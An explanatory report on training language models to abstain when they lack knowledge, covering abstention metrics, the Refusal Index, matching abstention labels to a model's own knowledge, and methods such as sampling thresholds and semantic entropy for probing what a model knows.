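# Training Language Models to Say "I Don't Know", and Synthetic Data for It

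## What abstention is and how it is scored

A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) abstains when it declines to answer a question for lack of knowledge, usually with some variant of "I don't know". Without training for abstention, a model tends to answer anyway. If asked for the birthplace of an obscure nineteenth-century chemist, it will normally name a town, and the reply will read the same whether the town is right or wrong. A false answer stated as if known is called a hallucination. Abstention training is meant to replace hallucinations with admissions of ignorance. Its main risk is that the model also declines questions it would have answered correctly.

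A language model acquires its facts during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Whatever it can later recall without documents or a search engine is called its parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that pretraining adjusts. The weights contain no index of these facts. Most developers do not disclose the text they used, and a model may fail to produce a fact even when the text contained it, as Yang, Chern and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023).

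The stages after pretraining mostly shape how the model replies. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example replies to questions, and they teach abstention by making some of those replies "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies of its own, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight replies to each trivia question. A right answer earned points, a wrong one lost points and an abstention scored zero. In most of their runs, each reply's score was compared with the average of the other seven. Nearly all work on abstention happens in these later stages, and *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, found no research on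 teaching it during pretraining.

### Three reasons to decline

Some questions have no answer. SelfAware, a test set from 2023, contains 1,032 questions that three annotators unanimously judged unanswerable. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), these include questions without a scientific consensus, speculation about the future and purely subjective matters.

In other cases an answer exists, but the text given to the model doesn't contain it. For example, a user might paste in a contract and ask for a renewal date that it doesn't include. The right reply then depends on the document, not on what the model remembers about contracts.

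Sometimes somebody knows the answer but this particular model does not. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) draws part of a 3,000-question test from obscure but true facts. The paper claims only that such facts should be hard for a model to reach, not that every model lacks them.

Training a model to say "I don't know" mostly addresses missing parametric knowledge. No model can answer an unanswerable question or find a renewal date in a contract that lacks one, but a chemist's birthplace may be a known question for one model and an unknown question for another. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between its known and unknown questions. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what a model holds in its parameters from what tests have confirmed it holds. Dataset builders have access only to the tested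 boundary.

Declining a harmful request differs from declining for lack of knowledge, although Wen and colleagues call both abstention. In this report, "refusal" means only declining a harmful request. The two kinds of reply can look identical. Asked for the phone number of a person who does not exist, a model should say that it has no such information; asked for the number of a real private individual, it should decline on grounds of privacy. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts around such contrasts and compared the internal activations of six models. Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety shifted the activations in similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 would mean identical directions). But a classifier trained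 to detect safety refusals recognised cases of declining for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one trained on lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

So the two behaviours overlap but are not the same, and training one can disturb the other. When Son and colleagues trained for safety first and knowledge second, general capability and correct answers dropped substantially, but training in the reverse order preserved both. Their analysis set is limited to prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. Its knowledge prompts concern invented or otherwise unsupported things, so real facts that a model never learned are largely missing.

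Hedged answers also need to be separated from abstentions. "I'm about 90% confident that it was George Washington" expresses doubt, but it still gives an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their model to reply in this style. Şenol and colleagues label hedges and abstentions separately but add them together in their first score, which measures restraint, so a model that hedged every reply would get full marks on it without ever abstaining. Some replies profess ignorance and then give the right answer, and Yang and colleagues count these as "loosely correct". Below, a reply counts as an abstention only if it offers no answer.

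### Counting the outcomes

Take a model that answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Treat those 600 as its known questions and the other 400 as unknown, which is the crudest of several ways to draw the boundary. After abstention training, the same model gives these results:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions (600) | 540 | 0 | 60 |
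| Unknown questions (400) | – | 100 | 300 |

The layout follows Wen and colleagues, who include no cell for unknown questions answered correctly. In real tests, models answer some unknown questions correctly, by luck or because the boundary between known and unknown was in the wrong place. Real training also makes a model get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, so the middle cell of the top row would be above zero.

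Every common measure is a ratio or a difference of these counts.

| Measure | How to compute it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers given ÷ all questions | 100% | 64% |
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 54% |
| Selective accuracy | correct answers ÷ answers given | 60% | 84.4% |
| Over-abstention | known questions abstained on ÷ known questions | 0% | 10% |
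| Abstention precision | unknown questions abstained on ÷ all abstentions | undefined | 83.3% |
| Abstention recall | unknown questions abstained on ÷ unknown questions | 0% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate (of all questions) | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate (of questions not answered correctly) | wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions) | 100% | 21.7% |
| Correct minus wrong | correct answers − wrong answers | 200 | 440 |

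Precision and recall are easy to confuse. Precision concerns the 360 abstentions and gives the share that were justified. Recall concerns the 400 unknown questions and gives the share on which the model held back. (Wen and colleagues also count wrong answers to known questions in the denominator of recall, which changes nothing here because there are none.)

Names vary from paper to paper, and sometimes one name covers two quantities, which is why the hallucination rate is in the table twice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test of factual recall, divides wrong answers by all questions that the model did not get fully right, including partly correct answers. That gives 21.7% for the example, where another paper might report 10% for the same behaviour. "Abstention rate" is even more ambiguous. Wen and colleagues use it for the share of all questions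 on which a model abstains, 36% in the example, while *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for what the table calls recall, 75%. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they share a denominator.

### Why no single rate is enough

A model that always abstains never hallucinates and has 100% abstention recall, but it is useless. Its coverage is zero, its over-abstention is 100%, and its selective accuracy is undefined because it gives no answers. A model that answers every question has zero over-abstention. Selective accuracy can also mislead, since a model could reach 100% by answering only the ten easiest questions.

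Plain accuracy has the opposite fault of rewarding guesses. It scores both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) documents this problem across mainstream benchmarks. In the example, accuracy falls from 60% to 54% even though the model makes 300 fewer false statements. High accuracy also does not imply that a model abstains when it should. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), the reasoning model o1 averaged 0.80 for accuracy and 0.66 for abstention recall, while DeepSeek R1 Distill, also a reasoning model, averaged 0.81 and 0.46.

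It is better to subtract wrong answers from correct ones, as AA-Omniscience does on a scale from −100 to 100. The trained model in the example would score 44. But only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero, so a model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have come fourth with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no real model came close to abstaining on everything. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

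Subtraction also makes one wrong answer cancel one right answer. Whether that weighting is correct depends on the use. Training in the example lost 60 right answers and avoided 300 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Terven and colleagues set the weighting explicitly with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns nothing. A model whose chance of being right is p therefore gains p − τ on average by answering, and should answer only if p exceeds τ. At τ = 0.5, training raises the example model's average score from 0.10 to 0.22. At τ = 0.85, where a wrong answer loses between five and six times what a correct one earns, training raises it from −0.25 to −0.004. That is still slightly below the zero it would score by always abstaining, because its selective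 accuracy of 84.4% is just under 85%.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it had higher coverage than a simpler confidence filter (30.9% versus 20.2%) and a lower error rate among the released answers (14.5% versus 23.0%). On NQ-Open, another question set, it also beat the filter but scored below always abstaining.

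A subtler problem is that these rates can understate what a model knows when it abstains. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on entities drawn from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity in 38.80% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% and Gemma in 58.67%. Llama abstained far more often, on about 31% of the questions. The paper interprets the equal match rates as equal breadth of knowledge. That seems premature, because Llama may well have known some of the answers it didn't give. Finding out would require making it answer those questions.

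### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that a more cautious prompt moves all the usual measures, even if the model has become no better at telling questions it knows from ones it doesn't. This ability is called discrimination. Suppose the example model had abstained on 360 questions picked at random. Coverage would still be 64%, but selective accuracy would stay at about 60%, because the abstentions would fall on right and wrong answers alike. This model and the original differ in discrimination, and the paper's Refusal Index ("refusal" here means abstention) tries to measure only that.

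The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the probability that a model abstains on a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. It equals 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions where it is more likely to err, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated. A single run of a test does not reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation in two passes. In the first pass, the model may abstain. In the second, they instruct it to answer every question it abstained on. Each question then has two yes-or-no marks, one for whether the model abstained and one for whether its answer, from either pass, was wrong.

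To get from marks to a correlation they assume a hidden score behind each mark. The model abstains when one score passes a threshold and errs when the other does, and the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The overall abstention rate fixes one threshold and the overall error rate fixes the other, which leaves only ρ. They choose the value that makes the observed counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation:

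Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

If the model's forced answers in the example were the same as before training, the four counts would be 300 (abstained, wrong), 60 (abstained, right), 100 (answered, wrong) and 540 (answered, right). The best-fitting ρ is then about 0.87 and the index about 0.86. Random abstention would give roughly zero.

There is fairly good evidence that caution alone does not affect the index. Pan and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. The index varied by 9% of its mean on average, compared with 22% for an F-score that combines accuracy with selective accuracy and 47% for a score that subtracts a penalty for errors. The index also agreed closely with a check that needs much more computation, in which they asked a model each question 100 times and counted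 the abstentions.

The paper's claim that the index ranks models consistently is weaker. Across eight test settings, the index's rankings agreed at 0.47 on a scale where chance gives 0.25 and perfect agreement gives 1, while plain accuracy reached 0.87. The index does better only after a statistical correction removes the influence of accuracy and abstention rate from every measure. It also needs about a quarter more questions than simpler measures to give a stable value. One published confidence interval, for Gemma-3-12B, does not contain its own estimate. Good discrimination on one reason for declining also doesn't guarantee it on another. Five models averaged 0.48 on recalling facts from Wikipedia, but 0.32 on a mixture that included questions whose supplied passage lacked the answer.

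High scores are rare. The 16 models tested on SimpleQA, most of them from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.12 and 0.52, well below the 0.86 of the invented example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the two top scorers, abstained on 93% of the questions and answered 2% correctly, while Qwen3-235B answered 38% correctly but scored 0.33. The index ranks Haiku higher because, by design, it doesn't account for how often a model answers, so it needs to be reported with coverage and selective accuracy.

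## Why the labels must match the model being trained

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with correct answers. The effect of each pair depends on whether the model's weights already contain the fact. Suppose a question asks for a chemist's birthplace and the answer is "Linz". If the weights already connect the chemist with Linz, training strengthens that connection and reinforces answering from memory. If they don't, the model can't infer the answer from the question. Training can still make "Linz" more likely by making the model more likely to name a town, or an Austrian town if the chemist's name sounds Austrian. After thousands of such pairs, the model has learned to produce an answer of the right form whether or not its weights contain the correct one.

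This habit starts before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as a model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never encountered. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had seen, so abstention training has at least some signal to use.

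One fix is to replace "Linz" with "I don't know" when the model being trained lacks the fact. Models differ in which facts they have learned, so the same question can need different labels for different models.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this account of guessing a precise form. They call a training example unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. The model can't work out the right reply to such an example from the question, but it can still lower its training loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise) by learning which replies tend to go with unfamiliar questions. The best it can do without using the question at all is an "intelligent blind guess":

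P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here P(y) is a probability distribution over replies, sᵢ is the target reply for example i, and L is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target reply. The sum is then smallest when the probability P gives each reply equals that reply's share of the targets in the unfamiliar examples. So the blind guess is a spread of towns if the targets are all different towns, and "I don't know" if every target is "I don't know". The hypothesis is that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and uses it whenever a later question is unfamiliar. The blind guess is an idealisation, since a real model can also use clues in the question, such as that "where" calls for a place.

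To test it on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues first identified the questions that were unfamiliar to their model, Llama 2 7B. For each question, they showed the pretrained model a few worked examples followed by the question, sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. They used this count as the question's unfamiliarity score and treated training questions scoring above six as unfamiliar. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the training set.

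| Target replies in training | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | Mostly wrong answers |
| Correct answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to randomly chosen questions, correct answers to the rest | A mixture of wrong answers and "I don't know" |

The third version is the control, with as many "I don't know" replies as the second. The model trained on the second version abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the model trained on the third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Since the number of "I don't know" replies was the same, the difference came from which questions they were assigned to.

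On unfamiliar questions, a model can reproduce the mix of answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. Kang and colleagues showed this with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They trained one model on target letters spread evenly over all four options. They trained a second on the same even spread for familiar questions, but on half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's probabilities moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C.

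The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, except that the reward determines the best blind guess. Kang and colleagues compared two rewards. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first also gave −3 for abstaining, while the second gave 0. The first rewards guessing, just as plain accuracy does. Under the second, which is equivalent to Terven and colleagues' scoring with τ set to 0.6, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 60%. As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward guessed more and models trained with the second abstained more. Nobody had to label questions as known or unknown, because each score depended on the model's own reply, so the reward adjusts to whichever model is being trained.

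That advantage can disappear when no program can check the replies and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether or not they were true, and when all were incorrect, it gave them low scores.

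Matching the labels to the model matters for longer texts, where reward models are most useful. Kang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write short biographies and plot summaries of films and books. To score them, they trained two reward models, also built on Llama 2 7B, one on texts Llama had written and the other on texts by GPT-3.5. The same automatic fact-checker labelled both sets. After reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on Llama's own texts, 64% of the claims in Llama's biographies were true, compared with 53% with the one trained on GPT-3.5's texts. For plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 47% for biographies and 45% for plot summaries.

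The proposed explanation is that GPT-3.5's texts contain true statements that a Llama-based reward model cannot verify, so the reward model learns to reward unfamiliar claims. Llama's own claims about unfamiliar topics are mostly false, so a reward model trained on them learns to give such claims low scores. Even accurate labels can therefore mistrain a reward model if the examples come from a model with different knowledge. However, the better reward model had also trained on the kind of text it would later score, which could have helped by itself.

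### What new facts do to old ones

Training a model on a fact it lacks can also damage its answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S model and EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from facts in the Wikidata database. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples, making 170 answers per question. They labeled the 36% of questions that the model never answered correctly as Unknown and divided the rest into three grades of known. The highest grade was for questions where the top answer was always right.

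They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown questions, gave every question its true answer, and tested the fine-tuned model on other questions. The model always gave an answer, so any drop in correct answers meant an equal rise in wrong ones.

It learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them barely changed the result. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every answer in the training set, and by then the harm was clear. Across all the training sets, a simple linear formula fitted the accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

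accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Learning an Unknown example thus lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. The effect was in the same direction, but less than half as large, on kinds of fact absent from the training set. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on Unknown questions. Its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. When they trained it only on facts from that best-known grade, its accuracy on them stayed above 98% throughout.

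They also tried abstention labels as a remedy, replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" in a set that was half Unknown.

| Training set | Stopped early: coverage | Stopped early: selective accuracy | After 50 passes: coverage | After 50 passes: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | 100% | 43.0% | 100% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown questions | 58.7% | 61.8% | 55.6% | 61.8% |

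Selective accuracy no longer falls with longer training. Multiplying it by coverage gives the number of right answers per 100 questions. With early stopping, the model gave about 36 right answers per 100 questions instead of 43, and about 22 wrong ones instead of 57. Right answers still fell from 36 to 34 with longer training, so the new labels reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model and warned that others might behave differently. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, and confirmed the effect. In its main results, for the smaller Qwen, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only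 known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

Gekhman and colleagues' explanation has held up less well. They thought the model was probably learning to give answers without a basis in what it knows. If so, the damage should depend on how many unknown facts a model learns, not on what they are about. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models which countries up to a million invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. Learning a million places with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with codes reduced it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily as the model's internal representations of the invented places became more similar to those of real cities, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names.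 Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

This is good evidence against a habit that spreads evenly to all questions. It is weaker evidence against a habit that spreads only between similar questions, because that would also produce a small effect for codes and a large one for realistic names. The result also doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model had never been able to answer. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of answers the model once had.

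The mix of facts matters as well as their number. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first trained the model on 2,000 of these people to control what it knew. When they fine-tuned it on unknown facts for one attribute and known facts for the other three, accuracy on the attribute with unknown facts fell by more than half. A small number of unknown facts did severe damage when the training set had no known facts of the same type, but much less when it had some.

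Researchers still disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question, and that forcing its attention layers to keep their earlier outputs reduced the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found attention patterns "remarkably stable" in their own small models and attributed the damage to the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network thought to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit the second view better, because training only the feed-forward layers caused almost exactly the same loss as training the whole model.

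The loss is also avoidable. Dang and colleagues recovered most of it by adding a small batch of known facts at the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier copy, which cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model learned nearly as many new facts. But neither method determines which questions a model should abstain on, so a model could keep all its old knowledge and still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

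### Labels borrowed from another model

Measuring what a model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to sort their questions for one model. Labeling a set of questions once and using it for every model would take much less computation.

Suppose models A and B can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, but only 40 of those questions are the same for both. A developer labels the questions by testing A, then uses the labels to train B.

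| Who knows the answer | Questions | Label made for A | What it teaches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | Answer | To answer what it knows |
| Only A | 20 | Answer | To guess |
| Only B | 20 | Abstain | To deny what it knows |
| Neither | 20 | Abstain | To abstain on what it doesn't know |

Every label is right for A, but 40 are wrong for B, even though both models know the same number of answers. If B followed the same pattern on similar new questions, it would answer 60 in every 100 and get 40 right. It would get 36 right on average if it abstained on 40 at random, so A's labels are barely better than chance for B. The 20 "guess" labels also come with correct answers that B doesn't know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that kind of example harmful.

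Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran this test on real models as a side experiment in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, which mainly compares training methods. For each of three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and labeled the question as known only if all ten were correct. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the Llama model on each set of labels. They tested all three copies on 11,313 questions, scoring them by which questions counted as known for the original Llama model. The figures are percentages of all test questions.

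| Source of the labels | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | Over-abstentions | Wrong answers | Correct answers + justified abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (its own) | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 |
| Mistral | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 | 69.00 |
| Baichuan | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 | 61.92 |

The model did best when trained on its own labels. An untrained Llama prompted to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer scored 66.93. The trained model scored slightly higher than that with Mistral's labels and lower with Baichuan's. Cheng and colleagues conclude that labels made for the specific model are necessary.

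Their figures support a weaker conclusion. With borrowed labels, the model's wrong answers fell from 6.00% to 3.31% and 1.71% and over-abstention rose, although borrowed labels should have made it guess more. Cheng and colleagues point out that the borrowed sets contained many "I don't know" labels, which made the model more inclined to abstain on every question. A model trained on its own labels would probably also have lost correct answers if its training set had contained that many abstentions.

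The method behind the Refusal Index can help separate extra caution from a weaker ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. Applied to these figures, with "unknown to the original model" in place of "answered wrongly", it gives roughly 0.63 for Llama's own labels, 0.60 for Mistral's and 0.52 for Baichuan's. On this calculation, Mistral's labels made the model much more cautious but hardly worse at telling the questions apart, while Baichuan's made it noticeably worse. The separation is imperfect because misplaced labels can themselves cause caution. If a model can't predict which training questions are labelled "I don't know", but most of them are, that becomes its most likely reply to almost any question, and Cheng and colleagues tested the model on its most likely reply. A cleaner test would give each training set the same number of abstention labels, as Kang and colleagues did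 with their random control.

The small drop with Mistral's labels also fits the main argument for borrowing. Models trained on similar text should have many of the same gaps, since an obscure chemist rarely appears in any model's training data. If A and B in the example shared 55 of their 60 known questions instead of 40, only ten labels would be wrong for B, five of each kind. Labels for questions about invented things should suit any model, because no model can have learned the answers. Kang and colleagues' random labels are therefore a worst case, and labels from a similar model should do considerably better. But borrowing may work for one pair of models and not another, as the gap between Mistral and Baichuan shows, and finding out how well the labels fit a new model requires testing it on at least a sample of the questions.

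Labels borrowed from a model of a different size are wrong in a more predictable way. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models had fewer questions labelled "I don't know". Suppose a large model knows 80 of 100 questions, including all 60 that a small one knows. Labels made for the large model would teach the small one to guess on the 20 questions that only the large model knows. Labels made for the small model would teach the large one to say "I don't know" to those same 20 questions, even though it knows the answers. If false answers are the greater danger, a developer who has to borrow labels is therefore safer taking them from a weaker model.

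## How a model's knowledge is measured

The studies described so far disagree about when a model knows an answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten attempts. Cheng and colleagues would label the question unknown, because they required all ten answers to be right. Gekhman and colleagues would label it known, because they reserved "Unknown" for questions the model never got right in 170 attempts. So even labels made for the right model depend on how the developer tested it.

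Testing a model with questions to find out what it knows goes by the name of knowledge probing. There are five main methods.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | A reference answer | One answer per question | Lucky guesses count as knowledge |
| Many attempts and a threshold | A reference answer | Usually 10 to 30 answers per question | Labels near the threshold are partly chance |
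| Disagreement among samples | A way to tell whether two answers mean the same | About 10 answers per question, plus comparisons | Repeated errors look like knowledge |
| Trained predictor | About 1,000 graded answers or more | One training run, then a single pass per question | Less reliable on new kinds of question |
| Probe of internal activations | Graded answers and access to the model's internals | A quick fit, then a single pass per question | Close to guessing on borderline questions |

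### One attempt

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model each question once and compare its reply with a reference answer. R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method, gets its labels this way.

A strict comparison can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, graded trivia answers by comparing strings, so they put ten worked examples before each question to keep the replies in the expected format. A loose comparison can accept wrong answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, accepted an answer if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That rule would accept "George Bush" for "George Washington", since half the words match, and would still reject "America" for "the US".

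Many newer studies use a language model to grade answers. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) checked their grader against a second model, though this check can't catch mistakes that both models make. The two agreed closely on three question sets (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was lower, at 0.83, on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, because some of its questions have several valid answers and the set lists only one.

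No grader can detect a lucky guess, because the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picked numbers at random would seem to know the answer about 75% of the time. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal that the model was guessing, but repetition does help when guesses are less likely to be right. A random guess at a four-option exam question is right 25% of the time, but ten random guesses include five or more right answers only 8% of the time.

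### Many attempts and a threshold

A single attempt is also unreliable, because models normally pick each word at random according to its probability and can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The table shows how often a question would get the label "known" under three rules, assuming independent attempts.

| True chance of a right answer | Right in one attempt | Right in at least 5 of 10 | Right in 10 of 10 |
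|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 60% | 83% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |

If a question counts as known when the model answers it correctly more often than not, one attempt mislabels the 60% question 40% of the time, and the five-of-ten rule mislabels it 17% of the time. Part of that improvement comes from counting a tie of five right and five wrong as known. The rule hardly helps with the 40% question, which it mislabels 37% of the time. With eleven attempts, ties are impossible, and the error is about 25% for both questions.

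The measured success rate becomes more precise only slowly as the number of attempts grows. For a question the model gets right 60% of the time, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with 10 attempts, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100. A developer can avoid this randomness by always taking the model's most likely answer, but then the question usually looks the same as one the model would get right 99% of the time.

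The threshold for counting a question as known still has to be chosen, however many attempts the model makes. A question answered correctly in seven of ten attempts scores 0.7. The model learns to answer it if the threshold is 0.5 and to say "I don't know" if the threshold is 1.0, although its knowledge is the same. Terven and colleagues' scoring offers a principled choice. Under it, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds τ, so the 0.7 question should count as known at τ = 0.5 and unknown at τ = 0.85.

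A threshold of 1.0 is hard to justify on those terms, because at τ = 1 a right answer scores zero. It also gets stricter as the number of attempts grows. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting it right in all of ten attempts, but only a 4% chance in all of thirty. The threshold will therefore label as unknown many questions that the model nearly always gets right, which encourages the model to abstain too often.

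Convenience can determine the choice of threshold. Kadavath and colleagues normally used 0.5, but for some results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they lowered it to 0.25 because their model solved so few problems more than half the time. A problem that the model solved in 10 of 30 attempts therefore counts as known in one of their results and unknown in another. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) avoids a hard cut-off by using the score itself to scale the training signal.

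### Disagreement among samples

A model's repeated answers to the same question should mostly agree if it has learned the fact and vary if it is guessing. Measuring how often they agree would therefore be a way to measure knowledge without reference answers.

The usual measure of scatter is entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. Applied directly to text, it mistakes variety of wording for doubt. A model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not unsure of the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues therefore compute entropy over meanings, in three steps:

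1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. A small language model trained to recognise implication makes this decision.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

The result is called semantic entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) × log p(c | x), summed over the groups c

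Here x is the question, and p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. In an example from the paper, the answers are "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). Their entropy is 0.94 if all three are treated as different answers. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can replace them. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

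Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on TriviaQA with OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model. Ten sampled answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting the meanings did nearly as well, at 0.79. The result depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, all the answers are identical, so the entropy is always zero. The best results came at a temperature of 0.5.

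*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

Grouping the answers is a weak point. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, so it treated a consistent model as unsure. Kuhn and colleagues had checked their grouping by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA. But Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested harder cases in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They gave implication models pairs of correct answers, one short and one wordy, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris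 as the French capital. The average similarity score was only 0.29. General-purpose text encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, made the opposite mistake and gave 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact.

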